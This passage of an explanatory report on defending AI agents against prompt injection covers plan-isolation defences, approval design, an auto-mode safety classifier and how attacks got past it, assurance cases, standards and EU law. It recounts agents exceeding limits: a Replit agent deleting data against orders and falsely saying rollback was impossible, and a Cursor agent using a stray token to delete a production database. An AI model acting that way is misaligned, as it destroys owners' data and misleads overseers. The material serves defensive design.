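The guarantee can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent never showed that text to its own planner, but it pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

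The same thing could happen if the shop's support assistant described a customer's complaint to a separate refund agent. The researchers fixed this by sending the trusted instruction and the untrusted data through separate channels, so that the receiving planner sees only the instruction. In their tests, which they ran with CaMeL's data policies switched off, the attack success rate fell from 0.2 percent to zero. A rule about who may receive applicant data could have blocked the outgoing email in the example, but the rules would have to cover every harmful action the second planner might add.

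CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every customer who gets a refund must also get a reply". Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. Their software follows every possible path through the plan and, if one breaks a rule, sends that path back to the planner for repair. This also avoids starting a job that a policy would block at the last step. The check sometimes rejects a safe plan because it simplifies how loops behave.

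### FIDES and the design patterns

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner work one step at a time. The planner sees trusted results directly, but the software replaces untrusted ones with variable names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a separate model answer a question about it. For example, it can request a yes or no on whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker may be able to change the answer, but a yes or no can't carry a hostile instruction. If the planner opens untrusted text, the system's policies restrict which tools it can use from then on.

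Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES without its policies. With the policies on, the researchers reported no successes. AgentDojo's scoring counted three, which they rejected after reading the logs.

Using a fixed attack matters less here than in tests of other defences, because a policy blocks a forbidden call however the attacker words his text. The labelling matters more, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be. A real company can overlook a field, such as the delivery notes in the shop's database, and the policies would then treat as trusted whatever a stranger wrote there.

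The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column shows how many tasks an agent could plan without seeing any untrusted data.

| AgentDojo tasks | No protection | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Can be planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 95% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 90% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56% |
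| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 57% |

In the computer-use study, FIDES also used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, because it sends the planner the full history at every step. CaMeL calls its planner only once.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a more general rule: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Taken literally, this would rule out the invented assistant, because its job is to pay refunds in response to strangers' emails. The shop can still follow the rule's intent by deciding in advance what a stranger may trigger. In the plan above, that is a refund of his own order at the price paid, within 30 days of delivery.

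### Whether strict designs remove the flexibility people pay for

People buy agents partly because they can handle tasks that nobody planned in detail. Zhao and colleagues argue that CaMeL is incompatible with open-ended agents, which choose their tool calls as they go. *Design Patterns* partly concedes the point. It says general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommends building agents for narrower jobs.

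The FIDES results suggest the objection is right about some kinds of work. An agent could plan 95 percent of the office tasks in advance, but FIDES completed only 59 percent. Much of that gap arose because the model used unnecessary tools or confused variable names. A better model helps. FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41 percent with GPT-4o. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that their protection reduced performance less with more capable models.

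In banking, FIDES was already close to the limit of what an agent can plan in advance, so a better model would probably help much less. Many of the tasks it failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to make a payment. Users want this, but it lets whoever wrote the file decide where the money goes. An agent can't follow instructions in a stranger's file and also be immune to them. For such tasks, the company has to accept the risk, restrict the possible payments or ask a person to approve them.

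Foerster and colleagues found that planners could often prepare for cookie notices, login pages and failed clicks in advance, although they had expected computer use to require constant reactions to the screen. However, the benchmarks may make strict designs look better than they would in practice, because AgentDojo's tasks are short and clearly worded. Real requests are often vaguer, which means the planner has to prepare for many more possibilities.

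The objection is weak for the invented shop, which needs the same few decisions made thousands of times and already has staff who can answer the unusual emails. Many real products are similarly limited, since most of the systems Pan and colleagues surveyed ran for at most ten steps. The objection is much stronger for an assistant meant to do anything its owner could do on a computer. Buyers of such an assistant currently have to choose between an agent that completes most tasks and one whose actions a stranger can't change.

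### The defences compared

| Defence | Guarantee | Cost | Remaining attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | None, but fewer attacks succeed | Retraining; no extra cost in use | Text tuned to the model |
| Spotlighting | None, but simple attacks succeed less often | Slightly longer input; encoding confuses weaker models | Text tuned to the marking |
| Classifiers and repeat runs | None | False alarms and extra computation | Disguised text; actions taken before the warning |
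| Least privilege | A limit on the money and records within reach | Programming; staff must handle exceptions | Anything harmful within the limit, such as an undeserved refund |
| Sandbox and restricted network | Code can't reach other files or addresses if the boundary is sound | Blocks some useful downloads and connections | Approved sites that pass data on; faults in the boundary |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add a step to the plan | 1.88 times the tokens and many failed tasks in computer use | False content, branch steering, requests passed between agents |
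| FIDES | No tool call that breaks the policies, if the labels are right | 16 to 46 percentage points fewer AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o; 29.6 times the tokens in computer use | False content; fields wrongly labelled as trusted |

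## Choosing which actions need human approval

Even with strict limits on its tools, the invented assistant can still do some harm, such as paying an undeserved refund on a genuine order. The shop could have an employee approve every action, but with 200,000 emails a year, staff would be doing most of the work the assistant was meant to save them. The shop therefore has to choose which actions need an employee's approval.

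### Sorting the actions

The choice depends on whether the shop can undo an action, how many people or systems the action can affect, and how much it could cost. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group of AI developers, recommends asking for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Actions that cost little and affect only one customer can usually run automatically. The software should refuse any dangerous action that the assistant never needs, even if an employee approves it, because an attacker might fool the employee too.

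| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach and cost | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the sender's own order | Nothing to undo | One customer, no cost | Automatic |
| Send a standard reply | No | One customer, little cost | Automatic |
| Refund up to $60 | Rarely, once the money has gone | One order, up to $60 | Automatic, within a daily limit |
| Refund $60 to $500 | Rarely, once the money has gone | One order, up to $500 | Approved by a person |
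| Refund more than $500, or pay a different account | Rarely, once the money has gone | Possibly thousands of dollars | Forbidden |
| Look up another customer's order | No, once a reply reveals it | Someone who never wrote in | Forbidden |
| Change the refund policy or these limits | Yes, but only after someone notices | Every customer | Forbidden |

### Why written instructions are not enough

The shop shouldn't simply put this table in the model's instructions. Two companies lost production data in a way that shows why, and neither loss involved an attacker.

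The first was the Replit deletion of July 2025, in which the agent acted despite an order to change nothing. Fortune (2025) identifies the user as Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, and reports that the agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he says in a later post, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback worked. A user who trusted the agent's account might have given up on recoverable data.

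Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases help because an agent working on the development database can't reach the production one, whatever the model writes.

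The second loss happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder Jer Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds. The project's written rules prohibited destructive actions that the user hadn't asked for.

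PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment histories and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later restored the data.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, and Crane says Railway offered no way to limit it to that. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both sides agree that the token could delete the volume and that Railway carried out the request immediately. A person who deleted the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours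 to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to requests from programs.

Crane also published a text in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The text is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to a question and may have produced a plausible explanation unrelated to the cause. Crane's main conclusion, which doesn't depend on this text, is that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" and that the enforcement has to be in the systems that receive the agent's requests.

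The data security vendor Cyera claims in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* to have found 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count can't show how often agents cause damage, but it suggests that the Replit and PocketOS incidents were not isolated.

Railway's new delay also reduces the need for approval. If the company has 48 hours to cancel a deletion, it can let an agent request one without asking anyone first, provided that someone checks the list of pending deletions.

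### What the approver has to see

When the assistant requests a $200 refund, the software should show the employee the order number, the amount and the account that will receive the money. Next to these, it should show the price paid, the delivery date and any earlier refunds, all taken from the shop's own records. It shouldn't ask her to approve a summary written by the model, because a hostile email that changes the model's action can also change its summary. She might read "broken kettle, qualifies for a refund" and approve a payment on a different order.

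Even when users see the exact action, it can be hard to judge if its effects are hidden. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

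A command can look harmless and still delete the wrong files. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a more recent case in which a developer told a coding agent to work on copies and leave his original files alone. The agent then emptied a test folder that contained links to his working files, and deleted 48,218 of the originals. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details are uncertain. If it is accurate, someone approving the command would have seen an instruction to empty a test folder, which is what the developer wanted.

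A person can also approve a series of reasonable actions that add up to something the company forbids. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies approval screens that link an action to earlier ones and show the combined consequences. At the shop, a $70 refund may look fine until the employee learns that it is the customer's fifth this month.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user can undo the action. One interviewee said that after they refused several requests, the agent carried on with another approach, and they couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The shop's software should therefore record a refused refund on the order, so that the assistant can't get it by asking again with a different reason.

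### Habitual approval

Claude Code originally asked its users before running most commands. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users had stopped reading the requests, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users also rejected 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything they see. The comparison is imperfect, though, because plans involve more matters of taste than single commands do.

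Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

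The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result in support of a feature that removes most of these requests. Real developers may well do better than 13.6 percent. These caveats are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the same sort of people did the same sort of work throughout.

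*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of automation in running online services, also treats excessive trust and loss of practice as established risks. For example, an employee who only approves refunds may gradually get worse at spotting a bad one. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) warns that pressure to release software can turn a manual check into rubber-stamping. The Frontier Model Forum says that approvals users passively click through could create an "illusion of oversight".

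Habitual approval also undermines a popular way of deciding when to give an agent more freedom. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by the writer Bala Priya C to make a type of action automatic once people approve about 95 percent of requests for it without changes. Irreversible and far-reaching actions would always need approval. The 95 percent threshold isn't based on measurements, and Claude Code's users already exceed it across all requests. A company using this rule could make an action automatic because its staff had stopped reading the requests before approving them.

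The shop can get better evidence by copying Anthropic's experiment. Every week or so, the software could show the employee a fake refund request with an obvious fault and record whether she refuses it. If she misses most of them, the shop should send her fewer requests or redesign the screen.

### What an "always allow" button does

People who tire of approval prompts often turn them off. In 80 of the file-damage reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. Anthropic says 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had, by June 2026, written a rule that let some commands run automatically. Many of these rules allowed every command, or allowed a program such as Python that can run any code, which in practice gives the agent the same permission. The Decoder, covering an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about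 20 percent of sessions and that users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience.

By default, IBM's coding agent, Bob, asked before running a command, but the user could choose "always allow". PromptArmor tested Bob in beta and published *IBM AI ('Bob') Downloads and Executes Malware* in January 2026. PromptArmor reported that if the user had chosen "always allow" for even one trusted command, hostile text that Bob read could make it download and run malware without further approval.

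TechRadar's *IBM's AI 'Bob' could be manipulated to download and execute malware* said the attack required the user to have given permission for any command, and called that quite a stretch. According to PromptArmor, it was enough for the user to have clicked "always allow" on a harmless command. That click also removed the check that could stop instructions in a stranger's text from running on her computer, though she would have thought she was giving up only one prompt. As with Cursor's list of permitted commands, the permission covered more than its name suggested. IBM (2026) announced Bob's worldwide release on 28 April, so PromptArmor's finding may not apply to the version now on sale.

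A standing permission is safer if it has explicit limits. The shop could let an employee approve "refunds up to $100 for orders in this faulty batch of kettles, until Friday", and the software would check each condition. A button that says "always allow refunds" would remove the approval step altogether.

### Approval by a second model

Anthropic's alternative is to have a second language model, called a classifier, approve actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, harmless actions on a fixed list, such as reading files, run without a check, as do file edits inside the user's project. The classifier judges the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and the content because hostile instructions usually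 arrive in it.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the same material and can overrule it. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones, compared with 0.4 percent for the full system. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6 percent and the full system missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

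In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, far more than the testers did. Keeping the human as a second check would have helped very little, because the testers had stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. However, these testers were tired of prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

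Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 prompt injection attempts against Anthropic's models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is only limited evidence that auto mode helps, because the newest models failed just 0.09 percent of the time without it or other extra safeguards. Another firm, Apollo Research, wrote attacks specifically to get past the classifier, which still missed 7 percent of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

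Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a harder test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Ordinary requests are usually clearer, so 81 percent doesn't estimate everyday performance, but a company can't assume a miss rate of 11 or 17 percent either. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

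The shop would also have trouble copying this design. A coding agent has a trusted user whose request the classifier can compare with the action. The invented assistant has only the shop's standing policy and an email from a stranger. A second model would need to process the email to assess whether the complaint justified a refund, but the same text that misled the first model could then mislead the second. The second model might still catch some bad refunds, but the shop shouldn't rely on it to justify higher spending limits.

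### Limits for the invented shop

At 200,000 emails a year, the shop receives about 550 a day. Suppose one in ten leads to a refund request, which makes 55. Of these, 47 are for $60 or less and average $30, and eight are larger and average $120. The shop might then set these limits:

| Size of refund | Who decides | Ordinary day | Limit in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $60 | The assistant | 47 refunds, about $1,400 | $2,500 |
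| $60 to $500 | An employee | 8 refunds, about $960 | $2,000 |
| Over $500 | Staff, without the assistant | Rare | The assistant can pay nothing |

The employee makes eight decisions a day, few enough that she can read each one. If the shop sent her all 55, no payments would be automatic, but she would probably decide less carefully.

To find the largest possible loss, the shop should assume that every refund is fraudulent and that the employee approves everything. The assistant could then pay out $2,500 + $2,000 = $4,500 in 24 hours. If the staff check the payments every weekday morning, the longest gap runs from Friday to Monday. In that time the assistant could pay three days of automatic refunds and, if nobody approves anything at the weekend, one day of larger ones:

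3 × $2,500 + $2,000 = $9,500

The limit has to apply to any 24-hour period. If it reset at midnight, an attacker could take $2,500 in automatic refunds just before midnight and another $2,500 just after.

These limits might not affect the thief from the earlier example, who got 43 refunds of about $40. Early in the day, he could collect his full $1,700. If honest customers had already received their usual $1,400, he would get about $1,100 before the automatic payments stopped. Honest customers who wrote in after that would have to wait for the staff. A lower daily limit would reduce the theft but stop payments more often on busy days. When the limit is reached, the software should alert someone and hold the remaining requests, because sending the employee 40 nearly identical prompts would encourage the habit that Anthropic measured.

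The shop can reduce the loss further with a delay like Railway's. If it holds automatic refunds until the next weekday morning, an employee can review the list and cancel suspicious ones before the shop sends any money. The customer waits a day, or a weekend at worst. The $9,500 would then be at risk only if the employee also missed the fraud on the list.

These figures hold only if one counter records every refund. The model must not be able to change that counter, and the assistant should not have access to any other credential that can make payments, or the shop would repeat PocketOS's mistake. The safest place for the limit is probably the shop's account with its payment company, if the company offers one. A spending limit also doesn't protect a customer whose address the assistant reveals, so looking up other people's orders is in the forbidden group.

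## Deciding whether to release: evidence, standards and law

Once the invented shop has set its limits and tested its assistant with attacks, someone has to decide whether the assistant may start answering real customers. Test results alone can't settle this, because an attack success rate of 0.2 percent may be fine for an assistant that pays refunds of up to $60 but far too high for one that can empty a bank account.

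Engineers in fields such as railways and nuclear power handle similar decisions with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. They state the claim, explain why it should hold, and give the evidence. They also describe the remaining risk and name the person who accepts it.

### An assurance case for the invented assistant

The shop could make a claim that is specific enough to test, unlike "the assistant is secure". It could claim that, with its present model, prompt and tools, a stranger who emails the assistant can't obtain another customer's data or cost the shop more than $9,500 between two weekday checks. The shop would argue that neither limit depends on the model's judgement, because the lookup tool checks who is asking and a counter that the model can't change stops the payments. The shop also claims that hijacks will be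 rare. That depends on the model, so it needs attack tests.

| Claim | Evidence | The shop does not release if |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers can't see other customers' orders | Direct calls to the lookup tool for customer A, asking for B's order | Any call returns B's order, or the program can't verify who sent an email |
| Losses stop at the limit | Fake refund requests, sent without the model, until the counter refuses them | A payment exceeds the limit, or the assistant can reach another payment credential |
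| Fewer than one hijack a year | 600 varied attacks on the finished product, none successful | Any attack succeeds, or the same attacks also fail with the defences off |
| Staff notice bad refunds | Fake requests with obvious faults, mixed into ordinary work | The employee approves more than one in five |
| Staff can stop the assistant | A weekend drill in which someone disables its credentials | The drill takes more than 15 minutes |

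The thresholds in the last two rows are the shop's own choices. The number of attacks, 600, is based on the earlier estimate of 200 hostile emails a year. If one attack succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.8 percent, or about 1.6 hijacks a year, so the shop would have to fix the weakness and test again with new attacks.

A clean result would prove much less if the shop repeated the same test until it got one. If the true attack success rate is 0.5 percent, there is about a 5 percent chance that none of 600 independent attacks succeeds. If the shop ran the test ten times and reported only the best result, the chance of having a clean result to report would rise to about 40 percent. The case should therefore list every test, including the failures.

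Some risk remains even if the assistant passes every test. A dishonest customer may get an undeserved refund on his own order, the model may give somebody false information, and an attacker may find a technique that nobody tried. The shop's head of customer service could accept these risks in writing, because she controls the refund budget and can switch the assistant off. The engineer who built it would be a poor choice, since he probably wants to see it released. Her acceptance should expire, for example after six months or when the model changes.

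She can accept losses on the shop's behalf, but she has less right to accept them for a customer whose address might leak. So the release can go ahead despite some undeserved refunds, but a single leaked order blocks it.

Assurance cases can go badly wrong when their writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. To guard against this, the shop could give someone outside the project access to the test logs and ask them to write the best argument against release.

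A more basic objection is that the evidence isn't good enough to support any such case. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies co-wrote, warns that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". This is a serious problem for the claim that hijacks are rare, but much less so for the claims about access and spending, because ordinary software tests can check those limits. If a company's case depends mainly on how the model behaves, the agencies' warning is a good reason to delay release or reduce the agent's powers.

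### What the standards ask for

None of the public standards described here sets a maximum attack success rate for agents. The European standards organisation ETSI sets the firmest testing requirement in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard requires developers to make sure that a system has been security tested before they release it, and requires the organisation that deploys it to test it again with the developer's support. It recommends but does not require using independent testers and repeating the tests after a major update.

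In the invented example, the platform's maker is the developer and the shop is the "system operator", so each would have to test. The ETSI standard requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but it doesn't specify which attacks to try, how often to try them, or what counts as withstanding them. A shop could therefore send its assistant one hostile email before launch and claim to have tested it.

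Another requirement in the standard may be more useful to the shop. A developer that can't resolve a security threat must tell the system operator, who must tell the users. Since nobody has fully solved prompt injection, a platform that follows the standard should tell its business customers that the threat remains.

The standard refers readers to a separate document on how to assess compliance. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described that document in January 2026 as still in development. The same month, ETSI (2026) announced a method for automated, continuous assessment, arguing that one-off audits are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing. All of this is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

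The six agencies' guidance, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), is broader but also voluntary. The agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommend red teaming, sandbox trials, and a phased release in which the agent gradually gains access and autonomy. They also advise organisations to keep evaluating the agent to decide when to extend or withdraw its powers, and to define in their policies who owns the risk. The last recommendation fits the named signature in an assurance case. For the shop, a phased release might mean that the assistant first drafts refunds, then pays those under $20, and reaches the $60 limit only after a few months.

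There is no pass mark partly because many agent security problems have no standard benchmark or method of adversarial testing, as the Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief explains. The brief divides responsibility among model developers, deployers, toolmakers, outside services and users. Deployers are responsible for conventional controls such as sandboxes, restricted access and monitoring. This division is sensible, but the shop cannot use it to tell when it has done enough.

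In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working on standards for AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported in February that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead the initiative. The law firm Pillsbury says the initiative covers methods for testing agents' security, and thinks the results may later influence procurement and regulators. NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework gives general guidance, and nobody can be certified against it.

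Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But the standard covers an organisation's policies and processes, so an auditor could properly certify a company without sending its agent a hostile email. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has more specific criteria for AI agents used in government, including testing them against unexpected inputs, checking that they stay within their access controls, and revalidating them periodically.

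A numerical pass mark would let buyers reject a product without understanding how its maker tested it. But attack success rates depend on the attacks and the number of tries, and developers would soon train their models on any fixed test that decided whether they could sell a product. Standards bodies would do better to require vendors to report the attacks, tries, tools and settings in a common format. They could set a strict pass mark now for limits enforced by ordinary software, for example that an order-lookup tool must never return another customer's order.

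### What an agent certificate proves

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a certification scheme for individual agents. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the scheme has more than 50 controls, some of which deal with prompt injection and unauthorised actions.

Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1*, describes how an agent is audited against AIUC-1. The vendor first decides which agents to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's documents and safeguards, helps to fill them, and then attacks the agent to test for prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Most companies need four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, which sells these audits, so his account is a better source on how they work than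 on how useful they are.

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a vendor of customer-service agents, says a certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says the requirements include quarterly third-party tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs. The certification company LRQA, an AIUC partner, mentions thousands of simulated attacks each quarter. AIUC-1 therefore prescribes more testing than the public standards. But neither Zeltser nor Sigman reports a maximum attack success rate, and thousands of attacks may use only a few techniques.

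A certificate's scope matters more to a buyer than the number of attacks used in testing. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to certify, including which tools and data connections. Suppose the shop's platform has a certificate for a support agent that searches help pages and writes replies. If the shop then connects its refund tool, the certificate doesn't cover whether a stranger can make the agent pay him.

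AIUC's business model also creates a conflict of interest. It writes the requirements, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it certifies. According to Sigman, it also helps vendors fix gaps before testing, so it partly checks its own advice. The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated.

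AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. This is a fair point, but it holds only if AIUC bears much of the losses itself and many certified vendors buy its policies. If a certified agent without a policy failed, AIUC would lose at most its reputation. AIUC also collects the certification fee immediately, while a large claim might take years to arrive.

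A certificate is useful evidence that someone tested the listed agent for relevant weaknesses and that an auditor found the required controls. It is better evidence on prompt injection than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001. It doesn't establish that the shop's version is secure, or that the tested version is still in use. The shop should follow Zeltser's advice by asking which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and requesting the latest quarterly results. It can add those results to its own assurance case, but it still has to test the refund tool.

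### Insurance as a test of security

Supporters of AIUC's approach hope that insurers will eventually impose the pass marks that standards bodies have not. In Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compared agents with cars, which independent bodies crash-test rather than leaving all the testing to the manufacturer. The article also describes how UL, which tests electrical appliances, grew out of the insurance industry.

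The comparison with cars is strongest on incentives, because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a product, and weaker on measurement. An attacker studies an agent's design to find its weakest point, unlike the concrete wall in a crash test. Car insurers also have records of millions of accidents, whereas agents are too new for insurers to know how often they cause losses or how large those losses get. A premium for an agent is therefore partly a guess, and a low one is weak evidence of good security.

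Many ordinary insurers are withdrawing cover. According to the law firm Fenwick, businesses used to rely on policies that didn't mention AI. A cyber policy might pay for a data breach that involved an AI system, and a professional liability policy for a software error. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms and is unrelated to the ISO that writes technical standards, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that one such form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury". That last category traditionally includes some violations of privacy, so the exclusion could matter if the shop's assistant publishes a customer's details.

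Some exclusions are much broader. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that applies to claims "in any way involving" the insured company's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Under this wording, an insurer might refuse a claim over a wrongly delivered kettle because the assistant had written one of the emails about it. Courts may read the clause more narrowly, but the shop would have to pay a lawyer to contest the refusal.

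Specialist cover is also available. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small and medium businesses in March 2026, according to the website Insure Your Agent. Before release, the shop should check its existing policies for AI exclusions and ask whether any covers money that its assistant pays to a fraudster. Liability insurance probably wouldn't, because it generally covers claims by other people.

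### What EU law requires

The EU's most direct duty to test AI products is in the AI Act, but that duty applies only to products the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity and resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its behaviour. It mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but its general wording seems broad enough to cover it.

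Article 9 also requires providers to test a high-risk system before release, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. The Act leaves providers to choose thresholds that suit the product's purpose. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding guide to help companies prove compliance until those standards are approved.

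The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, had come into force and delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses such as hiring and credit, and the second to AI in regulated products. The Act separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to do adversarial testing, but that duty covers the model, not the shop's assistant.

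The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess a product's security risks, carry out "effective and regular tests" and fix vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

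It is unclear how this Act will apply to prompt injection. It requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes this relevant. If regulators decided that every model that might follow an attacker's instructions had such a vulnerability, no company could sell an agent in the EU. They are more likely to look at specific faults, such as the weakness in the link filter that EchoLeak bypassed. No court can settle the question soon, because the duty doesn't apply until the end of 2027.

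Whether an agent counts as a product under the Act also depends on how it is supplied, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. A coding agent that users install on their computers counts as a product, and that product includes any remote service from its maker that the agent needs to work. But an agent that customers use only through a website generally doesn't count, even if it has the same model and powers.

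The new Product Liability Directive makes skipping tests riskier, though it doesn't require them. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. To decide whether a product is defective, courts consider the safety people are entitled to expect, including relevant cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability just because a hacker helped cause the damage.

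A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, such as its test records, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Manufacturers may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when they released the product. That defence would be hard to make for prompt injection, which researchers have described publicly since 2022.

The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and any data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses them privately. A person might have a claim against an agent's maker if the agent deleted their family photos. PocketOS would have no claim for its lost rental bookings, nor would the invented shop for a false refund, which is a purely financial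 loss to a business.

### Who answers for what an agent does

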